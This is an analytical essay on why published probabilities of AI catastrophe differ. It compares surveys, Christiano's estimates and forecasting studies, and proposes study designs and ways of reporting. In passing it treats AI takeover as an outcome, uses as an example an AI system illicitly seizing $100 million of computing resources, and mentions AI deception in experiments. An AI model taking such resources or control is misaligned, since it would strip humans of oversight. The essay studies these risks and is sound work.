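If we didn't have A's estimate of the narrow event in the first example, we would know only that it was between 0 and 20 percent. The definition could then explain anything from none of the gap to slightly more than all of it.

Public estimates often differ in their time horizons and conditions as well as their probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, gave a probability of more than 10 percent that AI would cause human extinction "within the next decade", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent for human extinction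 without specifying a horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

We can't tell from these numbers whether Irving is more worried about the next decade than Hubinger, because Irving might expect most of the danger to come later. Williams's figure is conditional, so to work out his overall probability we would also need to know how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is. If he gave a 30 percent chance to neither happening, and put the risk at 10 percent if either did, his overall probability would be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 10 = 28 percent.

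Two estimates can also look similar when they are for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. It then reports a survey of more than 270 experts, which found a "10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. In that survey, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

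The second figure also simplifies what the experts estimated. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they judged 18 of 24 risks to have *more than* a 10 percent probability of such an outcome within five years, assuming business as usual. If each of the 18 had a probability of exactly 10 percent and they were independent, the probability of at least one such outcome would be 85 percent. It would be 10 percent only if the 18 outcomes always occurred together.

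### Christiano's separate probabilities

We can isolate the effect of the definition by comparing one person's estimates of several events. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published such a set in 2023 because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
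| AI takeover, including by AI systems that other AI systems build | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's probability of "doom" could be anywhere from 11 to 46 percent, depending on the definition. The 46 percent combines 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a dystopia. Adding the 22 percent for takeover to the 20 percent for mass death would double-count the 11 percent in which both happen.

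Several details affect comparisons with other people's numbers. Christiano used "most humans die" to mean that more than half do, so the 20 percent is not a probability of extinction. The ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so converting the 46 percent into a probability for 2100 requires knowing when he expects that to happen. He also wouldn't describe the 9 percent for deaths without a takeover as "from AI", because the cause might be a war fought with new technology. A question about catastrophes "caused by AI" might leave those deaths out.

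One reader put the probability of an irreversibly worse future at 80 to 90 percent and had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20 percent than to 50. After seeing that Christiano's estimate was 46 percent, he said that they were not as far apart as he had thought, although neither of them had changed his mind about the future.

Another reader compared Christiano's figures with those of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin had said on a podcast that his P(doom) was about 12 percent and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 percent. The reader's own figures were 60 and 10 percent, respectively. If both of them mean the same thing by "doom", we have all four numbers for the identity. The gap between the reader's 60 percent and Buterin's 9 percent is 51 points. The definition accounts for 50 of those points in one calculation, because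 the two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, but only 3 in the other, because they strongly disagree about doom. Reporting only one split could therefore make the dispute look either almost entirely verbal or hardly verbal at all.

Christiano warned that his estimates varied from day to day, and that 50 percent might be 33 or 66 percent at another time. The difference between his 20 and 22 percent therefore means very little, but the gap between 11 and 46 percent is large enough to take seriously. His 2023 numbers also shouldn't be read as his current view. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

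### Sceptics and concerned experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after its larger existential risk tournament. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and discussing their disagreement.

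The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world output stays below $1 trillion or the population stays below one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The definition replaces the word "permanent" with a length of time, but it leaves out permanent disempowerment if the economy and population remain large.

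At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median for each group.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |
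| Any of the wider outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 points | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The report's summary says that disagreement decreased when the groups considered longer horizons and a broader set of outcomes. The table shows that widening the set of outcomes while keeping the 2100 horizon greatly reduced the ratio but increased the difference in percentage points. Disagreement fell by both measures only when the horizon was extended to 1,000 years.

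Comparing the concerned group's 35 percent for the wider outcomes with the sceptics' 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe gives a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The definition accounts for 15 or 7.5 of those points, depending on the calculation. Using the 40 percent for 1,000 years instead of the 35 percent gives a gap of 39.9 points, of which the definition accounts for 20 or 29.9.

The two groups' totals over 1,000 years were similar, but the sceptics thought that most of the danger would come after this century. They gave 12 percent to a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and 20 percent to one between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned group gave 3 and 1 percent. A government deciding what to do before 2100 would therefore get very different advice from the two groups.

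The sceptics gave a higher median probability than the concerned group, 4 percent compared with 2 percent, to human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being by 2100. They also gave weight to futures that the main definition excludes, such as a collapse from which humanity recovers. Another possibility they raised, a gradual merging of humans and AI, did not clearly fit the study's criteria.

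These group medians do not have to add up, because each may come from a different person. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6 percent, but the 30 percent in the table comes from their median of 70 percent for none of the outcomes happening. Applying the identity to each pair of participants would avoid this problem and show whether the medians are typical of a group of only 11 people.

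The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures, and asks how much the results would change with better definitions. The institute's newer surveys don't repeat the comparison exactly. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a question from spring 2026 about the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10 percent of the world's population. An answer to that question would not show how the 2023 figures for existential catastrophe have changed.

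### The AI Impacts wordings

The research group AI Impacts has put similar questions to much larger samples. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered researchers who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six leading venues.

The 2023 survey asked about the worst outcomes in three ways. The general question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

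| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5% | 16.2% |
| From inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year limit makes the event narrower, and the mean is lower, as expected. But the second version is also narrower than the first. Any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, while misuse of AI could cause extinction without any loss of control. A consistent person cannot give the second version a higher probability than the first, yet its median was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

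Different researchers answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But chance differences between large random groups should be small. If the groups had similar beliefs, the narrower definition can only have lowered the answers, so the wording must have raised them by at least 3.2 points on average to produce this result.

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none shows how much of the total comes from each. For Christiano, at least, outcomes in which most people survive made a large difference to the total.

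AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The median answer to the general question was 10 percent, double the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

Round numbers may explain much of that contrast. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. If many people choose between 5 and 10 percent, the median can jump from one to the other when a few of them change their answers. The people in the sample changed but the wording did not, so the definition does not explain the increase. Portfolio also notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, and that the answers were more than 18 months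 old when they were published. They are the newest in the series, but they predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the general question. Using the survey's wording makes the comparison with human answers fairer, but a single wording cannot show how much the models' answers depend on it. The title also calls the outcome "existential risk", a term the question does not use.

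The surveys contain an even larger wording effect on another subject. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was whether every *occupation* could be fully automated, the date was 2116. In the following survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 difference as an example of framing effects in surveys. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the surveys do not know why the difference is so large.

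### When the wording changes but the event does not

The gap between two survey answers can include a third component, which the identity leaves out. People may give a different number when a question describes the same set of futures in different words or asks for the answer in a different form. This response effect is easy to mistake for an effect of the definition.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge *descriptions* of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of description $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

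$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support. If we list the parts of $A$, its support tends to increase, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them seem more important:

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

Suppose "a disaster caused by AI" has a support of 10 and "no disaster" has 90, giving a probability of 10 percent. If someone considers takeover, misuse and other AI disasters separately, these might have supports of 6, 5 and 4, which add up to 15. The probability then rises to 15/105, or about 14 percent, although the event is the same.

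In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average was 58 percent. Other students gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to any other natural cause, which adds up to 73 percent.

Listing parts can also lower the estimate if the examples are unusual, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People who read a list of uncommon causes of death followed by "any other disease" gave a lower probability than people who read only "disease". Mentioning strange scenarios in a question about existential catastrophe could similarly make it seem less likely.

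Support theory may help explain the result about inability to control AI, since naming a mechanism makes it easier to imagine. The same effect could have influenced estimates for the wider outcomes in *Roots of Disagreement*, which participants considered as a list. The extinction estimates for 2100 show no clear sign of this, though. The concerned group's medians were 12 percent for deliberate extinction by AI, 3 percent for unintentional extinction by AI and 0.5 percent for extinction through human misuse. These total 15.5 percent, which is below the group's 20 percent for existential catastrophe, a category that also includes collapse. The sceptics' medians total 0.06 percent, half their figure for existential catastrophe. The medians for separate outcomes need not add up to the median for the outcomes combined, so this is only weak evidence against an effect.

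The form of the answer can matter even more. When people answer in percentages, 1 percent is a natural choice for something very unlikely, and anyone who means one in a million has to type 0.0001. In a follow-up to its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction caused by AI. The median was a few percent among people who answered in percentages, but well below one in a million among others who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events for comparison. The examples may have contributed to the difference by suggesting that very small probabilities are reasonable answers.

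A "1 in X" question doesn't necessarily reveal people's real beliefs, because it may pull answers down just as a percentage question pulls them up. On a percentage scale, some people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea.

All these effects can occur together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range and the mean was 50.5 percent, about 34 points above the mean for AI researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question added a condition about "unimpeded" development, people selected a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed. We cannot work out how much each of these contributed to the difference, because they all changed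 at once.

### A design that separates the effects

To separate the effects, a researcher should change one feature at a time. She could start with a broad event and a narrower one included in it, and write a short and a detailed description of each. The short description of the narrow event might be "nobody is alive on 31 December 2100". The detailed one could add "whether because of war, disease, an AI takeover or any other cause". Without the words "any other cause", it would describe a different event.

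She would then randomly assign each participant to one of the four descriptions. Suppose these are the average answers, which are invented:

| | Narrow event | Broad event |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 4% | 9% |
| Detailed description | 6% | 14% |

Only the event changes across a row, so the definition adds 5 points in the first row and 8 in the second. Only the description changes down a column, which adds 2 points for the narrow event and 5 for the broad one. Comparing a short description of the narrow event with a detailed description of the broad one would give a difference of 10 points, which a researcher might attribute entirely to the definition. The ratio between the two events is steadier, with the broad event about 2.3 times as likely as the narrow one in both rows.

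She could repeat the experiment with "1 in X" answers, making eight groups. Both formats should come with the same examples of rare events, or with none, so that only the format differs. If people still rate the broad event about twice as likely as the narrow one, the effect of the definition does not depend much on the format, even if all the answers are much lower.

The identity requires each person to estimate both events, but the first answer may influence the second. Someone who has just given 9 percent to the broad event will probably make sure to give the narrow one less. The researcher can randomise which question each person gets first, and ask the other only after everyone has answered their first. The first answers then show the effect of wording without influence from the other question. With both answers, she can calculate the two splits for every pair of participants.

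Participants might still understand the same words differently. To check, she could ask them to sort a list of futures, such as the earlier seven, after they have given their estimates. If one person counts a future of digital descendants as extinction and another does not, part of their disagreement is about the definition. She could then ask for the probability of each disputed future and recalculate their estimates using a shared definition.

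This design needs many people. If answers typically vary by about 25 points from the average, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups four times out of five would take about 1,100 people in each. Dividing the 1,489 researchers who answered AI Impacts' latest extinction questions into eight groups would leave about 186 in each, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points. Comparing each person's two answers could detect smaller effects with fewer people, but the two answers would be less independent of each other.

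## Choosing what to report

Once the estimator has tested her definition, she has to decide what to publish. In the example with seven futures, her simple population rule gave a probability of 3 percent, while the event she meant to capture had a probability of 8 percent. She could publish either number, both, or something else, depending on what her readers need.

### One dated event

The simplest option is to report the 3 percent estimate with a list of the futures that the rule misclassifies, such as permanent disempowerment (4 percent, wrongly excluded) and a willing move to digital life (0.9 percent, wrongly included). Readers can then correct the estimate themselves. For example, someone who regards the move to digital life as a disaster would leave it in.

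The drawback is that the headline number leaves out most of what worries her, and people who quote it will probably drop the list. But a single dated event works well when many people have to answer the same question, or when she wants to track her estimate over several years. It is also enough if a decision depends on that event alone. Someone thinking of building a shelter, for example, needs to know the probability that nearly everyone outside will die, and the chance of a permanent dictatorship has little to do with that.

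### Several events side by side

She could instead give a separate probability for each outcome, as Christiano did and as the three-endpoint proposal would allow. The outcomes in her list don't overlap, so readers can add up the probabilities of those they consider catastrophic. If they did overlap, she would also have to give the probability that at least one of them happens.

The events can also be points on a single scale of severity. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises a 2020 paper by the institute's Seth Baum. Baum points out that any definition of existential catastrophe sets a minimum severity, such as the collapse of civilisation or human extinction, and the probability is the chance that some event exceeds it. An estimator can report a probability for each of several minimums. She might give 9 percent to a disaster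 that kills more than a tenth of the population, 3 percent to one that kills more than half, and 0.2 percent to one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. A scale based on deaths doesn't work for disempowerment, which might not kill anyone.

Each event needs its own definition and estimate, and journalists will probably quote only one of the numbers. The extra work is worthwhile if readers have different values or are choosing between policies that address different outcomes.

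### An interval

Suppose she simulates 10,000 futures, of which 300 are clearly catastrophic, 9,200 are clearly not, and 500 are undecided. Some are undecided because the simulation stopped too early, like the records for which a monitor returns "?", and others because her definition doesn't cover them. She can report a probability of 3 to 8 percent. The lower figure is correct if none of the undecided futures is a catastrophe, and the higher one if they all are.

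The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, which he calls *partial identification*, for problems such as missing survey answers. If 600 out of 1,000 people say they have a job, 300 say they don't, and 100 don't reply, the employment rate in the group is between 60 and 70 percent. We can't narrow this range without assuming something about the 100. A quantity is *point-identified* if the data and assumptions allow only one value, and *partially identified* if they allow a range. If $c$ is the share of futures that are clearly catastrophic and $u$ is the undecided share, then

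$$c \le P(\text{catastrophe}) \le c + u$$

This interval is different from a margin of error. With 10,000 simulated futures, sampling error makes each end uncertain by about half a percentage point. Simulating a million would reduce that error but leave the 5-point gap between the ends.

Running each simulation for longer can narrow the interval. In the five-state model, the interval runs from 21 to 67 percent after 1,000 simulated years, but after 5,000 it is less than 2 points wide and includes the exact answer, 41 percent. The estimator could also clarify her definition or assume, for example, that at most half of the 500 undecided futures are catastrophes. That assumption shrinks the interval to 3 to 5.5 percent, but only for readers who share it.

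All these intervals also assume that her model is right. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies Manski's idea to doubt about the model itself. If one model that fits the evidence gives a 5 percent chance of doom and another gives 80 percent, the data are consistent with anything from 5 to 80 percent, and choosing an encoding only picks a point in that range. The author calls the range "prior-free", but it covers only a core set of models that hold most of the posterior probability, and the posterior depends on the prior. Including every model that fits the evidence, however contrived, would give a range from 0 to 100 percent.

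A commenter in the forum discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented* proposes making the interval wider for more unprecedented events, because past successes show only that people can forecast with a certain precision in certain fields. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell an estimator how wide to make her interval. Anyone with the simulations can count the undecided futures, so she should report the interval due to those futures separately from her doubts about the model.

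An interval is less convenient than a single number for calculating expected value. It is most useful when the definition leaves many futures undecided, especially if both ends of the interval lead to the same decision.

### A panel that decides what counts

She could also leave the unclear cases to a named panel. For example, she might say that AI has caused a catastrophe by 2040 if at least five of nine named historians agree that it has. The panelists can interpret phrases like "meaningful influence" in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. But the estimate is then a forecast of the panel's ruling, which may be mistaken. A panel is reasonable for a near-term event that its members will survive, such as a financial crash in which AI's role is disputed.

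Relying on a panel to decide whether a catastrophe has happened fails for extinction, because nobody will be left to rule. Suppose a forecaster gives 2 percent to extinction, 4 percent to a form of disempowerment that the panel would recognise, and 94 percent to neither. If the question is void when the panel cannot meet, the chance of a "yes" among the remaining cases is 4/98, or about 4.1 percent, although the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent. The definition could add that the answer is "yes" if everyone is dead. That would complete it, but after extinction nobody could apply it or pay the forecasters who were right. The panel may also fail under disempowerment, since a regime that controls the world could control the panel.

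These problems disappear if the panel makes its decisions now. She could give the members short descriptions of 200 simulated futures, ask them to classify each one, and count the futures that split the vote as undecided in her interval. The members can classify extinction as easily as any other outcome, but they have to use today's concepts and may miss something the descriptions omit.

### Why ordinary evidence may not settle a disagreement

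Two people who agree on a definition may still give very different probabilities. The LessWrong essay gives two reasons why more data might not bring their estimates closer.

The first is *evidential screening*. A model in which AI eventually destroys humanity and one in which everything turns out well may predict the same history up to now. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds between the models by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other. If these probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not overcome the difference in priors.

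That depends on when the catastrophe is likely to happen in each model. Suppose its chance is 1 percent a year in one model and 0.01 percent a year in the other. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 0.004 percent in the first model and 90 percent in the second, so a safe millennium would favour the second by about 21,000 to 1. Safe years provide no such evidence against a model in which AI is harmless until it becomes more capable than any system built so far. Many fears about superintelligence have this form, so screening is a problem for them, but not for every model of an unprecedented catastrophe.

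The second reason is *differential screening*, in which rivals update in opposite directions on the same data. Suppose a new AI model finds many "zero-day" exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook might conclude that AI's abilities are outpacing our control over it, and raise her estimate of doom. Someone with the outlook of Bostrom's surgery paper might expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI, and lower his. (The author presents these as hypothetical reactions.)

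The author models the gap between the rivals' log-odds as a random walk, in which each observation makes the gap wider or narrower by a fixed step. If more than half of the observations widen it, the rivals tend to move apart. If the fraction $q$ that widen it is less than half, the expected number of observations before they agree is

$$\frac{\text{initial gap}}{\text{step size} \times (1 - 2q)}$$

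With a gap of 10 bits and steps of 1 bit, the formula gives 50 observations if $q$ is 40 percent and 500 if $q$ is 49 percent. The author says the time grows "superexponentially" as $q$ approaches one half, but under this formula it grows only in proportion to $1/(1-2q)$.

Some evidence suggests that rivals do reason from different causes. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. It separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and traces the disagreement about existential risk to the causal ones. But people can often test causal claims. In the exploit example, the rivals disagree about whether governments will respond with effective regulation, and a few years of observation might show who was right.

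The main objection in the comments on the essay is that the everyday world already provides a huge amount of relevant evidence. People who argue about AI doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents challenge those models with other facts. The commenter who raised it thinks that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could resolve these arguments using present information, and could even simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligence.

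The author replied that data help only if they are more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If a doom model and a safety model predict today's algorithms and politics equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, however many facts there are. Many possible universes fit the record, and unlimited computing power would not show which one is ours. Someone with a perfect forecast of every atom would still have to decide whether the final arrangement counted as "doom".

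This last point concerns the definition, so it doesn't show that the evidence is uninformative. The rest of the reply assumes that the two models already fit the record. But when a fact contradicts a model, its supporters may have to add an exception. In the essay's framework, exceptions make the program longer, which lowers its prior weight. Everyday evidence can therefore change the odds even between models that end up fitting the record, though nobody has measured how much it changes them for AI doom.

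### An agreed precursor

The author proposes that rivals agree beforehand on an observable precursor. In one of the essay's examples, Yudkowsky and Bostrom agree that an AI system would have to acquire $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own before it could cause doom. In another, public health experts agree that a novel pandemic requires sustained transmission between humans. The rivals must also agree beforehand whether observing the precursor should raise or lower their estimates.

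A necessary precursor sets a limit on the risk. If the catastrophe $C$ cannot happen without the precursor $R$, then

$$P(C) = P(R)\,P(C \mid R) \le P(R)$$

If the precursor has a 5 percent chance of happening, the catastrophe has at most a 5 percent chance. If 40 percent of futures with the precursor end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent.

The limit is only as reliable as the claim that the precursor is necessary. An AI system might take over using computers that its developers gave it legally, or people might gradually hand over control. If the estimator assigns these routes a total probability of 1 percent, the limit rises from 5 to 6 percent. The limit in the pandemic example is more reliable because sustained transmission is almost part of the meaning of "pandemic".

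The agreement should also cover the direction of the change and include dates, because a necessary precursor can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe depending on when it happens. Learning only that the precursor happens at some time can never lower the probability, because the new probability is $P(C)/P(R)$, which is at least as large as $P(C)$. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the precursor first happens before 2030, while AI systems are still weak, and 5 percent of those cases end in catastrophe. There is a 20 percent chance that it first happens later, and 50 percent of those cases end in catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 10.5 percent. Learning only that the precursor happens at some time raises this to 35 percent, but seeing it happen before 2030 lowers it to 5 percent.

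A precursor can narrow a disagreement even if it never happens. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of happening each year under a dangerous model and a 2 percent chance under a safe one. One person starts with 80 percent confidence in the dangerous model and another with 10 percent. After 20 years without the precursor, their confidence falls to about 6 percent and 0.2 percent, so the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to about 6.

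This works only because both accept the same yearly rates. Beard and colleagues describe several studies that multiply the probabilities of each event in a chain. Two of them estimated the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza more dangerous. They used the same steps, a laboratory infection followed by a biosecurity failure, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

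We also can't tell from a precursor how likely the catastrophe is to follow. Cosmos Institute contrasts AI with COVID, where researchers could use hospitalisation data to predict deaths and then check the predictions. No tested model connects the rate at which AI systems deceive people in experiments with the probability of extinction.

An estimator who reports the probability of a precursor replaces the question she cares about with one that people can answer sooner. This is worthwhile if rivals accept that the precursor is linked to the catastrophe, someone will notice it, and there will still be time to act. For example, an AI system's theft of $100 million of computing resources would be little use as a warning if disaster followed within an hour.

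### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends two further measures that do. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

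Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If we use only the sides we have seen, we might estimate the probability as 1/3.

He writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, so experts with very different views can give the same probability. An expert who claims to know everything relevant, with [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who claims to know almost nothing, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], both give 25 percent. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25 percent for the first expert and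 99.7 percent for the second.

In one worked example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident that there will be a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide how to treat the remaining 85 and 80 percent.

| Treatment of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
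| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, so Plausibility is 100 percent. Their shared ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.32 is Belief.

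In the next two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, giving 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. This result is lower than either expert's figure because the rule counts each expert as independent evidence against catastrophe. In the last two rows, the analyst keeps only 30 percent of the weight each expert assigns and treats the rest as ignorance.

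Belief ranges from 3 to 32 percent for the same two statements, so an analyst should not guess what the experts meant. Lohn recommends asking them for a probability, then asking how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. He acknowledges that experts may find these questions no easier to answer accurately, and that the rules can give strange results. The rules also assume that the experts are independent, so for experts who have read the same articles, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging. With 30 percent reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2 percent.

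Lohn sets aside the question of how much destruction counts as a catastrophe, and his method can't answer it. An estimator therefore still needs a definition before using Belief and Plausibility. These measures are most useful when the main aim is to show readers how little anyone knows, though few people are used to interpreting them.

### Whether policy needs the number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or their record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither past cases nor a reliable theory for extinction by AI, and forecasters' judgments vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction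 by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

A good forecasting record does not show that someone is right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. To distinguish them reliably with a standard logarithmic score, we would need about 100 million forecasts if they forecast different events, or about 100,000 if they forecast the same ones. Even the smaller number is unrealistic for most forecasters, so someone who routinely gives 1 percent to one-in-a-million events can have an excellent record.

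They accept forecasting as research, but they worry that governments might restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, because of numbers that nobody can justify to the public. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, so a policy should work well in that case too.

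Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about forecasting AI milestones, but a milestone's definition can still make a forecast less useful. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this by performance on graduate exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy.

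Baum takes a more moderate position, arguing that quantifying a risk is important only when the number affects a decision. If an action reduces the risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however likely the risk is. Policymakers may also learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the estimate itself.

Beard and colleagues, to whom Baum was replying, think numbers are necessary for setting priorities and for decisions that reduce one risk but increase another. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), their answer to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox emphasise the context in which people use a probability. They also note that "existential catastrophe" can be a descriptive term or a value judgment, so an estimator should say which she means.

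Governments can act without agreeing on a probability. Cosmos Institute mentions four ways to do this: funding several approaches, setting limits on observable harms, starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and requiring milestones before spending more. But a rough probability may still affect how much governments spend and where they set the limits.

### Testing the definition on a decision

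The estimator can check whether her choice of definition matters by applying it to an actual decision. Suppose a policy costs $k$ and removes a fraction $r$ of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of $L$. The policy is worth adopting if

$$P > \frac{k}{rL}$$

Suppose the loss is 100 units and the policy removes a fifth of the risk. The table shows what to do if the probability is 3 percent, as it is under the simple rule, or 8 percent, as it is for the intended event.

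| Cost of the policy | Threshold | Decision at 3% | Decision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | 2% | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1 unit | 5% | Reject | Adopt |
| 2 units | 10% | Reject | Reject |

The definition changes the decision only when the policy costs 1 unit. For the other two policies, people who use different definitions can agree on what to do without settling which definition is better. Likewise, if the estimator reports an interval of 3 to 8 percent, narrowing it could affect the decision only if the threshold is inside it.

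This calculation assumes that the policy reduces every kind of catastrophe by the same fraction, which is rarely true. A shelter might help people survive a pandemic, but it wouldn't prevent a dictatorship. It is more accurate to add up the benefits for each outcome $i$:

$$\text{benefit} = \sum_i (\text{reduction in } P_i) \times L_i$$

Suppose a shelter reduces the chance of extinction from 2 to 1 percent, AI audits reduce the chance of permanent disempowerment from 4 to 3 percent, and each costs 0.8 units. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and disempowerment a loss of 60, the shelter's benefit is 1 unit and the audits' benefit is 0.6, so only the shelter is worth the cost.

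This result depends on how bad we think disempowerment would be, not on whether we call it an existential catastrophe. If we consider it a loss of 90 units instead of 60, the audits have a benefit of 0.9 and are worth adopting too.
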